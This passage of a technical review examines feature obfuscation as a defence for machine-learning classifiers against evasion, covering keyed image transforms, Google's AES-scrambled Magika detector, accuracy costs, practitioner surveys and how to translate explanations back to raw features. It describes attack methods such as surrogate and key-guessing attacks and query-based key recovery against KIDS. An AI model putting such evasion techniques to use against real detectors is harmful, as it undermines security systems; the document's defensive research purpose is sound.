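A defender can also train several classifiers, each with its own key, and add up their scores. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to regain accuracy lost to shuffling. On CIFAR-10, one classifier using shuffled images misclassified 47% of unaltered images, and 25 together misclassified 39%. An ordinary classifier misclassified 21%.

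Taran and colleagues had more success with a milder transformation. They rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and used the key to reverse the sign of some of the finer patterns, which left the broad shapes intact. With 15 classifiers, the error rate was 19% on unaltered images and at most 23% on images altered by Carlini–Wagner attacks.

In an independent test, the protection weakened as the number of classifiers grew. Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, gave the attacker the training data and the design, but not the keys or weights. The attacker trained a copy of the defence with different keys and used an iterated gradient attack on it. Going from 3 classifiers to 15 raised the defence's clean accuracy from 81% to 84% but lowered its robust accuracy from 50% to 39%. Adversarial training had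 70% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack.

Hu and colleagues explain that the sign changes hardly alter how an image looks, so classifiers trained with different keys are too similar. Adding classifiers probably makes this worse, because the defender and the attacker each average over more keys and the two averages grow closer.

They conclude that different keys must produce clearly different outputs, since an attacker could otherwise guess any one of many equivalent keys. Their defence scrambles the image, uses a network to remove the attacker's changes, and then unscrambles it for an ordinary classifier. The scrambling method, the Baker map, cuts the image into vertical strips and rearranges the pixels of each strip into full-width rows. The key is the list of strip widths. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78% with the scrambling and 62% without it. But a 32-pixel-wide image has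 only about 47 million keys, few enough for a computer to try if the attacker has any way to recognise a good one. None of the four attacks that Hu and colleagues describe involves learning a substitute for the encryption.

### Cheaper training and one key per device

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledge that well-designed attacks can bypass the earlier scheme. To produce keyed classifiers for ImageNet with less training, they start from networks that others had already trained and retrain only the first and last layers, once for each key. With several keys, the system chooses one at random for each image.

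Clean accuracy was about 72% with one, three or five keys, compared with 80% for the original network. To attack the five-key version, MaungMaung and colleagues built copies of it with guessed keys and averaged the gradient over them. The success rate was 8.5% with one guessed key, 10.9% with three and 14.8% with five. They did not try more than five, so the rate might be higher with more guessed keys.

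This version also keeps the weights of the retrained layers secret. An attacker can no longer carry out the bypass directly, because they lack part of g. But the defender now has to protect these weights as well as a short key.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, propose giving every phone or car its own key. An attacker who took one device apart could then fool that device, but the same images should not fool the others. The researchers retrained a larger network using both full retraining, which adjusts all of its weights, and LoRA, which needs less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains additional ones, fewer than 2% as many. In the attack below, the attacker retrains the same public network with a guessed key and uses it as a surrogate.

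| Retraining | Block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 × 4 | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Full | 16 × 16 | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 | 81.1% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 8 × 8 | 79.9% | 7.6% |
| LoRA | 16 × 16 | 79.7% | 0.7% |

The original network had 85.1% clean accuracy. With LoRA and 16-by-16 blocks, using a different key from the attacker's gave almost no protection, although that version has the most possible keys. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not fully adapt the network's first layer to the shuffle. Another likely reason is that the defender's and attacker's networks share nearly all their weights, so their mistakes are similar.

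The fully retrained networks look much safer, but the test left out adversarially trained surrogates and bypasses, the two attacks that had worked best for Rusu and colleagues. The only surrogates were the original network and copies with guessed keys. An attacker who took one device apart to get its weights could try a bypass on that device.

### When the attacker can ask questions

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the right key. AprilPyone and Kiya state this explicitly. Even their "black-box" attacker queries the model with a guessed key. Rusu and colleagues make the same assumption for LINAC.

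This suits a service that requires each user to supply the key, like a password. But AprilPyone and Kiya also suggest storing the key inside a self-driving car. The car would then apply the right key to every camera image. Anyone who could show it pictures and observe its reactions could search by trial and error for a change that fools the classifier, without learning the key.

A classifier's answers can also reveal the key itself, as they did with KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system that Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented in 2010. KIDS cuts each message into words at a secret set of characters, which is the key, and learns which words are normal. An attacker without the key should not know which words the system will check. Tapiador and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS*, showed that someone who can send messages and observe the system's responses needs only a small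 number of queries to recover the key.

An attacker can exploit this scheme by testing parts of the key separately. For example, if "login" is common in normal traffic, the attacker can send a message that repeats it with a candidate character between the copies. If that character is in the key, the system splits the message into familiar words. Otherwise, it treats the message as one long, unfamiliar word and rates it as more suspicious. The attacker can therefore test the 256 byte values one by one instead of searching all 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of them.

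### How a classifier's key differs from a cryptographic key

With a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does, so an attacker cannot tell when a guess is close. A classifier's transformation can't easily work this way. It has to keep similar inputs similar, so a nearly correct key will often give a nearly correct result. The search for the inversion key exploited this, and the bypass also relied on gradual improvement.

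The weights of g depend on the key because the defender trained g on inputs transformed with it, whereas a cipher's published algorithm contains no trace of its key. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. The bypass extracts enough of the key's effect from the weights to make the secret useless, without recovering the key itself.

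Replacing the key is also slow, because g has to be retrained to match. MaungMaung and colleagues' ImageNet network took about 15 hours to retrain fully on four high-end graphics processors. That may be acceptable for one server after a leak, but a manufacturer that had given every car its own key would need a separate retraining for each key it replaced.

A keyed defence may still be possible. Rusu et al. accept a theoretical argument by Garg et al. that a classifier could be secure because adversarial inputs, though they exist, would take too long to compute. When Rusu et al. wrote, building such a classifier for a real task such as image recognition was still an open problem.

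### Hiding features to detect an attack

A secret can be safer if the deployed classifier never uses it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a determined attacker will eventually get past any classifier that answers queries. It proposes leaving some informative features out of the classifier so that the defender can use them to detect such evasion.

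In the toy case, the defender could remove "reads contacts" from the detector. The malicious app's score falls from 4 to 3, still above the threshold of 2. The app's author adds a music player and a map, the score drops to 1, and the app passes. The author can't learn that reading contacts is suspicious by querying the detector, because that feature no longer affects its output. The defender, who still records the feature privately, can notice that an unusual number of approved apps read contacts, and then retrain the detector.

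Sethi and colleagues support the idea with experiments on what attackers learn from classifiers that use all the features. They trained 50 linear models, each on a random half of the features, and measured the share of attacks that had evaded the classifier on which these models disagreed. If the models disagree about an input, the attacker has probably imitated only some of the features of a legitimate input, and the defender has a chance of spotting the attack.

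One study compared two attackers who see only whether the classifier accepts each input. The simple attacker uses any input that gets through. The careful one trains similar models on the classifier's decisions and keeps only the inputs on which those models strongly agree.

| Dataset | Detectable share, simple attacker | Detectable share, careful attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 62% | 19% |
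| Mouse movements of people and bots | 19% | 0.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 8 | 73% | 22% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | 66% | 16% |

Nearly all of the careful attacker's inputs evaded the classifier, and far fewer of them stood out afterwards. Because the classifier used every informative feature, the attacker could learn from it what a legitimate input looks like. A stricter classifier, which accepted only inputs close to known legitimate ones, was harder to evade in some tests, but the attacks that succeeded were even less conspicuous.

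Sethi and colleagues say that hiding features brings no direct benefit against the first evasion. The classifier has less information and may be easier to fool. Secrecy also protects the features only from attackers who learn by querying the classifier. Sethi and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the training data, but an attacker with similar data could work out which features are informative without any queries. The defender could also reveal the secret by blocking each suspicious input immediately, because the attacker could use those refusals to learn about the hidden features.

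## Why does obfuscation cost accuracy, and is that why it is little used?

Obfuscation can reduce accuracy by destroying information that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, by scattering patterns the classifier relies on, or by making its answers vary at random. These losses have probably deterred some developers, but they do not seem to be the main reason feature obfuscation is little used. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy more and still became a standard method among researchers, while several obfuscation schemes that reduced accuracy very little failed against adaptive attacks. Many firms never consider the loss of accuracy, because they do not expect anyone to attack their classifiers.

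### Lost information

Suppose the toy detector adds its six features into the same three buckets as before: SMS with music, contacts with settings, and root with maps. An app that only sends texts and runs root commands has bucket totals of 1, 0 and 1, and so does an app that only plays music and shows maps. The original detector scored these apps 5 and −2, and flagged only the one that sends texts. A classifier that receives only the bucket totals must give both the same label. If one is malicious and the other harmless, it will get one of them wrong however well the defender trains it.

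Information theory gives a general version of this limit. The mutual information between the features X and the true class Y is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the features, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. According to the data-processing inequality, no transformation of the features can increase this quantity:

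I(T(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose half the apps in a collection are the malicious texting kind and half are the harmless music kind. Before we see an app's features, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether it is malicious. The raw features remove all of that uncertainty, so I(X;Y) = 1. The bucket totals are the same for every app, so I(T(X);Y) = 0 and a classifier that uses them can do no better than random guessing.

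The loss of accuracy depends on which features share a bucket. Putting music and maps in the same bucket would not reduce the original detector's accuracy, because both have a weight of −1, so only their total affects the score. A reversible transformation also keeps all the information.

The inequality holds because anyone who has the raw features can compute T(X) and classify that, so the best classifier for raw features is at least as good as the best one for obfuscated features. This applies only to the best possible classifiers, whereas a real one learns from a limited number of examples, and some features will mislead it by chance. That may be why deleting 10% of the features slightly raised clean accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested random deletion on Windows audit logs.

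### Lost structure

AprilPyone and Kiya trained a network on ImageNet photographs whose pixels had been fully shuffled, and it reached only 10% accuracy. Shuffling destroys no information, since anyone with the key can put the pixels back, so in principle a classifier could do as well on shuffled images as on ordinary ones.

A full shuffle of the pixels lowers a convolutional network's accuracy because the network slides small filters across the image, often three pixels by three, and uses the same weights at every position. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner will normally respond to a vertical edge anywhere. After the shuffle, the nine pixels under the filter come from nine unrelated parts of the picture, and from a different nine at each position, so no single set of weights can pick out edges. The toy detector loses no accuracy when its features are shuffled, because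 it gives each feature its own weight and the weights move with the features.

The hash function MD5 is the extreme case. Two different apps almost never get the same MD5 string, so by the measure above hashing loses practically no information about a collection of apps, but a classifier can learn nothing from the hashes.

Google found a workable point between these extremes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for Magika, a neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send attachments to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers divided these into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambled each block with a secret key, using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES normally applies 10 to 14 rounds of scrambling, but they used only one and trained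 the network on the result.

One round of encryption had little effect on accuracy, while further rounds lowered it significantly. The extra rounds spread each byte's influence more widely. In standard AES, changing one byte of a block alters four bytes after one full round and all 16 after two, so similar files soon become dissimilar. The extra rounds destroy no information, because anyone with the key can still decrypt the block.

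Accuracy also depended on how AES links blocks. Nasr and colleagues encrypted each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always produced the same scrambled bytes. Many file types begin with a fixed marker, and the network can learn the scrambled version of that marker instead. Accuracy fell much more in another standard mode, where the result for each block also depends on the blocks before it, so a familiar pattern looks different whenever something earlier in the file changes.

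### Noise in use

A defence that draws new random values for each input adds errors of its own. With half its features deleted at random, the toy detector flags the same malicious app only 45% of the time. Voting over many draws can recover some of this loss, because different draws leave different features visible. Repetition can't recover the loss from buckets, because two apps with identical bucket totals always give the classifier the same input. In the one-number example of Gao and colleagues, voting raised clean accuracy from 76.0% to 84.1%, the level without a defence.

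Voting over many copies of a file takes more computing time, and it cannot make up for very heavy deletion, because each copy then contains too little of the file. Huang and colleagues' malware detector votes this way, but its accuracy still fell to 83.7% when it deleted 99.9% of the bytes.

Randomness has another drawback that accuracy figures do not measure. A randomised model may classify the same input differently from one run to the next (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). A mail filter might block an attachment one day and deliver it the next, and if a customer complains, the support team may be unable to reproduce the error.

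### When the cost is small

Compression costs little when the data are sparse, meaning that each input has only a few of the possible features. Suppose a detector has a million yes-or-no features and hashes them into 10,000 buckets, about 100 to a bucket. In an app with only 100 features present, nearly every one of them will have a bucket to itself. The chance that a given feature shares its bucket with another one present is

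1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁹ ≈ 1%.

If every app had half of all the features, each bucket would add up about 50 of them, and the total would carry almost no information about any single feature. Bucketing makes the toy detector less accurate because it has so few buckets.

Redundancy among features also limits the loss of accuracy. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues extracted more than a million features from Android apps for the Drebin malware detector. They kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and harmless apps, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Most of the other features either carried little information or duplicated information in the 10,000.

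A defender can even compress the data without looking at them. A random projection multiplies the list of features by a matrix of random numbers, so that each obfuscated feature is a random mixture of all the raw ones. In 1984, the mathematicians William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that such a map can nearly preserve the distances between points. In a later form of their result, N points fit into k dimensions with every squared distance changed by at most a fraction ε, provided that

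k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For a million files and a tolerance of 20%, k is about 3,200, whether the files started with ten thousand features or ten million. Files that were far apart stay far apart, so a classifier can usually still separate them.

Malware researchers used random projection before it was used against evasion. Guo and colleagues list among earlier malware classifiers a 2013 paper by Dahl and colleagues, *Large-scale malware classification using random projections and neural networks*. That paper used the method to shorten a very long list of sparse features enough to train a neural network on it.

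If a projection preserves distances, an attacker's changes generally move a file about as far in the obfuscated features as in the raw ones. The projection hides what each number means but doesn't make the classifier less sensitive to those changes. Principal component analysis can protect more because it removes directions in which an attacker could move the input, but those directions sometimes also carry useful information, so removing them can lower accuracy. A transformation that does not reduce accuracy may therefore provide little protection.

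How much accuracy a classifier loses also depends on the difficulty of the task. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their scrambling worked because file types differ so much from one another. They warn that a classifier that relies on subtler patterns could lose much more accuracy.

### What a small loss means in security

Losing one percentage point of accuracy can create many false alerts because security systems examine huge numbers of harmless files. If a detector scans a million of them and wrongly flags one more in every hundred, it produces 10,000 extra alerts. An analyst who spends five minutes on each would need about 830 hours to clear them.

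Real attacks are also rare, so false alarms quickly outnumber them. Suppose the detector scans those million harmless files along with 1,000 malicious ones, and catches 950 of the malicious files.

| Harmless files wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 950 | 4.5% |

For this reason, Demontis and colleagues report how much malware the detector catches when 1% of harmless apps are wrongly flagged. Many papers on obfuscation report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell how many false alarms a defence would cause. In the audit-log tests, for example, deleting 80% of the features lowered accuracy by 0.91 percentage points on a test set that was half malicious. The false-alarm rate would not change if all the new errors were missed malware, but it would rise by 1.8 percentage points,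 or about 18,000 per million harmless files, if they were all harmless programs wrongly flagged.

LEMNA shows why differences of this size matter. Guo and colleagues used its explanations to find out why a PDF malware detector made mistakes, then retrained the detector with extra examples. Its errors on 3,000 files fell from 41 to 15, which raised accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. An obfuscation scheme that lowered accuracy by the same amount would have cancelled out this improvement.

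Accuracy also influenced Google's decision about Magika. Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had up to 15. They did not pursue it further, partly because even a small drop would affect millions of users.

### Does lost accuracy explain the low use?

Lost accuracy is probably not the main obstacle, judging by the three methods that Guo and colleagues cite. All three papers reported small losses, yet the methods did not spread as they should have if accuracy were the main obstacle. Athalye and colleagues had reduced one of them, the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, to 0% accuracy under attack in work released in February 2018, eight months before the conference where LEMNA appeared. By then, anyone who followed the research had a better reason to avoid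 random resizing than its small effect on clean accuracy.

The Magika tests allow a more direct comparison because one team tried several defences on the same classifier. The attacker did not have the private model but could train many surrogates.

| Defence | Effect on clean accuracy | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with different random settings | Little or none | Nearly as vulnerable as if the attacker had the real model |
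| Secretly changing which bytes the network reads | Little or none | Attack success above 90% |
| Making the public model's gradients differ from the private model's | Little or none | Protection shrank as the attacker trained more surrogates |
| Adversarial training | 99% → 97%, or below 90% | Failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training allowed for |
| One round of AES with a secret key | Small | About 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

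Google deployed the AES version in Gmail. Another form of feature obfuscation, secretly changing which bytes the network reads, barely reduced accuracy but did not stop an attacker with enough computing power. Adversarial training was neither accurate enough nor protective enough. In this case, at least, a defence needed to preserve accuracy as well as stop attacks.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, yet researchers have adopted it far more widely than any obfuscation scheme. On an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from 2020, an undefended network classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained network from 2018 classified 87.14% of ordinary images and 44.04% of attacked images correctly. The best entry at the time, which used adversarial training with extra data, reached 91.10% and 65.87%.

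Researchers accepted a loss of seven or eight points of clean accuracy for protection that held up in independent tests. When Rusu and colleagues tested block shuffling, it kept a clean accuracy of 97%, but its robust accuracy fell to zero once they bypassed the key. This suggests that adaptive attacks damaged feature obfuscation's reputation more than lost accuracy did, at least in research.

### The rules of the benchmark

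Standard benchmarks may have reinforced this preference. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to rank defences using the same collection of attacks, called AutoAttack, for every entry. To keep the results reliable, they accept only classifiers that meet certain conditions, which rule out most obfuscation schemes:

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The gradient is generally not zero | Rounding pixel values, and other steps with no usable gradient |
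| The same input always gives the same result | Random deletion and random resizing |
| The classifier does not solve an optimisation problem for each input | LINAC, which trains a small network on every image |
| The attacker knows the whole model | Any protection that depends on a secret key |

Principal component analysis could qualify, because multiplying by a known matrix is an ordinary differentiable step.

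Schemes excluded from the benchmark's ranking get less attention from researchers. They are also left out of its library of more than 80 trained models, which developers can download and use.

The rules exist partly because such defences have a poor record. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences that break the conditions on gradients, randomness and optimisation often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The RobustBench package description exempts defences with provable guarantees from this criticism, an exemption that would cover some methods that vote over random copies. Croce and colleagues accept that their restrictions could bias the ranking, and say they will lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence. The benchmark appeared two years after LEMNA, so it cannot explain why obfuscation was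 rare in 2018.

### What practitioners say

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why firms do not deploy defences against attacks on machine learning. Some objected to losing accuracy. One, whose models served a bank, said the security staff would have to adapt because less accurate predictions would lose the bank money. Another interviewee thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack might otherwise ruin the project.

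But lost accuracy can only deter people who have considered a defence, and few of those interviewed had. Only one reported testing a model for weaknesses to such attacks before release, and nobody monitored models for attacks afterwards. Responsibility was often unclear. Data scientists expected the security team to handle the problem, but the two groups hardly spoke. Projects also had tight deadlines, and one person estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. None of the interviewees knew of a ready-made tool, and several said they would look for one in the software libraries they already used.

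Feature obfuscation does badly on several of these points. A keyed scheme requires someone to store the key, keep it secret and retrain the classifier if the key leaks. LINAC roughly doubles the computation for each image, and voting repeats the classification many times. But a single AES round adds less than a microsecond per file, so speed was not an obstacle for Gmail.

Many firms also doubt that anyone will attack them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About half rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Only three described an evasion attack that had happened. In one, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. In the other two, self-driving cars misread images, though the respondents doubted that this was deliberate.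 People who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that an attacker could not access the data or that the attack made no sense for their product.

This scepticism is probably weaker in IT security, where obfuscation would be most useful. The 15 respondents who worked in that industry rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the others did. Across the whole survey, firms that had experienced or expected attacks had more safeguards in place.

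Lost accuracy was a larger concern in the most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 professionals what adopting security practices would affect most in a machine-learning project. About two-thirds chose accuracy, and the rest were evenly split between the time a model takes and its overall performance. This fits the explanation in LEMNA, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited it partly at a security conference and partly among their university's alumni. The respondents were also saying what they expected, not describing a defence they had tried and rejected.

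All three groups of researchers asked about defences in general, not about feature obfuscation. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that practitioners at 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. If firms rarely defend their classifiers at all, their low use of feature obfuscation needs little further explanation.

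*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that firms are right not to use most defences against gradient attacks in network intrusion detection, because they are expensive and bring little return. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade such a system. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

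Another possible obstacle is the loss of interpretability. Guo and colleagues write that security practitioners hesitate to adopt deep learning because they cannot see how it reaches decisions or find out why it makes mistakes. Replacing features such as "sends SMS" with numbers that have no plain meaning would make both harder, even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Security without hiding the features

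A defender can also make evasion harder while leaving every feature readable. Demontis and colleagues do this by limiting how much a classifier may depend on any single feature. Their starting point is that, for a weighted sum, the drop in score per changed feature can never exceed the largest weight:

[f(x) − f(x′)] / ‖x − x′‖ ≤ max |wⱼ|,

where ‖x − x′‖ counts the changed yes-or-no features. They therefore train the classifier with an upper and a lower limit on its weights. This forces it to spread its decision over many features, and the attacker has to change more of them.

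Suppose the toy detector can't give any sign of harmless behaviour a weight below −0.5. The malicious app now scores 2 + 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.5. Adding music and maps lowers this only to 4.5, still far above the threshold of 2, and the app's author has no other harmless features to add. But an app that sends texts, reads contacts and has a settings page used to score 1 and pass. It now scores 2.5, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would let it through again, but the detector would still flag an app that reads contacts, runs root commands and has a settings page, which used to pass with a score of 2 and now scores 3.5. If that app is a legitimate backup tool, the detector has lost some accuracy.

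With 10,000 features instead of six, the loss of accuracy was small. Demontis and colleagues tested their method on Drebin, using about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps and an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. The standard version's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while theirs fell that far only after 15 were changed. On unaltered malware, their version detected slightly less than the standard one. They chose the limits on the weights by balancing security against accuracy on unaltered apps, and gave accuracy far higher priority.

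They also trained a version that used only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. An attacker cannot easily remove these features without breaking the app. But this version detected significantly less ordinary malware than the one that used all types of features. Leaving out the other features discarded information that limiting the weights had kept.

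If many features show roughly the same thing, a defender can compress the data by discarding most of them, losing little information. This approach instead keeps them all, so that the attacker has to change them all. Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between a short list of important features, which is efficient but easy to evade, and a long list, which is harder to evade.

Their method also has limits, because after enough changes a malicious app can have nearly the same features as a harmless one, and then no choice of weights will separate them. They attribute this to the choice of features rather than the learning method. Obfuscating those features would not help, since two apps with identical raw features also have identical obfuscated ones. If the transformation is random, the obfuscated features can differ, but the difference is only noise.

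### Where hidden features remain in use

Companies still keep features secret, as with PDFRate's undocumented features and Cylance's encrypted model, but usually without transforming them in a way that affects the classifier. This secrecy does not reduce accuracy or require retraining, which may be why it is more common than the schemes researchers propose. Successful attacks on both products showed that it also gives less protection than it seems to.

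Gmail's version of Magika is the clearest case of a company deploying full feature obfuscation, in which the classifier is trained on scrambled input. Conditions were unusually favourable because the task tolerated scrambling, the classifier ran on Google's own servers, and Google could keep both the key and the trained weights private. Google also had a specific reason to make the private model different, because it had already published an earlier version. Nasr and colleagues do not claim that the defence would stop an attacker who had full access to the system or could make very many queries.

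There may be other, undisclosed deployments. A vendor that hides its features to hinder attackers has little reason to announce its methods, and the low use that Guo and colleagues describe partly reflects what companies choose to publish.

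## How can an explanation be translated back to raw features?

A developer can explain the classifier g on its obfuscated features and translate the result back to raw features, or can treat the transformation and the classifier as one system and test how raw features affect its output. Translation is simple for a shuffle and takes one matrix multiplication for a linear transformation. For a hash, it usually requires the original input as well as the mapping. Testing the whole system works for almost any transformation, but the developer has to run the transformation many times. The two methods sometimes give the same feature different amounts of credit, even when both are applied correctly.

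### How LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a decision

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to one decision. All three can work from a classifier's inputs and outputs alone.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. It makes many variants of the input, for example by deleting random words from a message, and records the classifier's output for each. It then looks for the simple model h that minimises

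Σ π(u) · [f(u) − h(u′)]² + Ω(h).

Here u is a variant, u′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the variant still contains, π(u) gives more weight to variants close to the original, and Ω(h) penalises complicated models. h is usually a weighted sum of a few words, and the weights are the attributions. In one test, a classifier distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

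SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Let v(S) be the classifier's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and the others take values from other examples. With n features, feature i receives

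φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In other words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and take the average. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

For a weighted sum of independent features, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). If we compare the toy malicious app with an empty app instead of an average one, SMS gets 2, contacts 1, root 3 and settings −2, which add up to the app's score of 4.

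Guo and colleagues built LEMNA because they found that existing explanation methods suited security data poorly. Many were designed for the convolutional networks common in image analysis, whereas security classifiers are often recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item, or plain multilayer ones. LIME treats features as independent, but a byte of machine code means little without the bytes around it. LIME also assumes that the classifier's boundary is roughly straight near the input, which is often false for complex networks. Mistakes also matter more in security, because one wrongly highlighted byte can mislead an analyst about what a program does, while a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object do little harm.

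LEMNA starts as LIME does, by blanking random sets of features and recording the outputs. Instead of one weighted sum, it fits a mixture of K of them:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ),

where βₖ is the list of coefficients in sum k, πₖ is that sum's share of the mixture, and εₖ is an error term. A constraint called the fused lasso keeps the coefficients of adjacent features close together:

Σⱼ |βₖ,ⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for each k.

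A small limit S forces the fit to group neighbouring features. LEMNA then picks the weighted sum that best matches the classifier near the input and reports the features with the largest coefficients.

Guo and colleagues used 500 variants and six sums for both classifiers. They set S to 0.0001 for machine code and to 10,000 for PDF features, which are relatively independent of one another. In one machine-code example, the network correctly found the start of a function, and LEMNA attributed the decision mainly to the bytes with the value 90 just before it. Compilers often pad the space between functions with that value, which is a do-nothing instruction.

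### Translating afterwards or explaining the whole system

All these tools change features and record the effect on the output, so the developer has to decide which features to change. If the tool changes the obfuscated features, it explains g at the point z = T(x) and returns a score for each number in z. The developer then uses the mapping to convert the scores back to raw features, as Guo and colleagues suggest for LEMNA.

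If the tool changes the raw features, the system computes g(T(x)) for each variant, so the scores already apply to the raw features. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work this way. Even if a text classifier converts words into numbers that people can't interpret, LIME can delete words from the text and report which ones affected the prediction.

| | Translation | End-to-end explanation |
|---|---|---|
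| Model explained | g, on obfuscated features | g(T(x)), on raw features |
| What the developer needs | The mapping, and often the raw input | A way to run T, with any key, on many altered inputs |
| Work left at the end | Converting the scores | None |

LEMNA needs only inputs and outputs, so a developer who can run T could apply it to T and g together without a written mapping. Guo and colleagues write that LEMNA is not directly applicable to classifiers trained on obfuscated features, which is true if the developer applies it to g alone.

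An attacker could do the same to any system that returns scores and allows enough queries. LEMNA used 500 variants per explanation, and *TextExplainer*, a version of LIME in the free ELI5 software library, makes 5,000 by default. The mapping therefore gives the developer an advantage mainly over attackers who cannot make that many queries.

### Shuffles and rounding

If the features were only shuffled, translating an explanation back only requires relabelling its scores. The shuffled toy detector takes its inputs in the order maps, root, SMS, settings, contacts, music. For the malicious app, these inputs get scores of 0, 3, 2, −2, 1 and 0. The developer looks up input 2 in the key and reports that running root commands contributed 3. For a shuffled image, each pixel's score goes back to the pixel's original position.

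Relabelling is enough only if the explanation tool ignores the order of the features. LEMNA's fused lasso groups neighbouring features, which may be unrelated after shuffling. With the setting that Guo and colleagues used for machine code, it would give these unrelated features nearly equal coefficients. The much looser setting for PDF features should cause little trouble. LIME has a similar problem with images because it usually removes patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patches. An end-to-end explanation avoids both problems because the tool works with the features in their original order.

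Rounding also treats each feature separately, but a rounded value can be translated back only to a range. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced each person's age in US census data with the midpoint of an age band, then trained a model to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned the age 29.2. An attribution for the value 29.2 therefore describes the effect of being under about 41, not the effect of the person's exact age.

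For rounding, translation and end-to-end explanation agree exactly if the developer uses KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP scores. KernelSHAP creates each variant by taking some features from the input and the rest from a background example. As Patel proves, rounding a feature before or after this mixing gives the same variant, so the scores are identical as long as the background examples are rounded too. The same argument applies to a shuffle, or any transformation that handles features one at a time. It does not apply to LIME, which draws its variants differently. In Patel's test, translation and end-to-end explanation gave LIME coefficients that differed by up to 0.016.

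Even an exact translation describes the classifier with rounding, not the one without it. In all six of Patel's banding schemes, rounding changed the attribution for age by more than rerunning KernelSHAP did, although the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang et al., 2025) shows that someone could choose the bands to make a feature look more or less important.

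### Linear transformations

Principal component analysis and random projection both have the form z = Ax, where A is a matrix. Suppose an explanation tool finds that, near some input, g behaves like a weighted sum of the obfuscated features with coefficients b. Then

b · z = b · (Ax) = (Aᵀb) · x,

so multiplying b by the transpose of A gives the coefficients of the raw features.

For example, take an image with two pixels, p and q, and two obfuscated features:

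z₁ = 0.8p + 0.6q
z₂ = −0.6p + 0.8q

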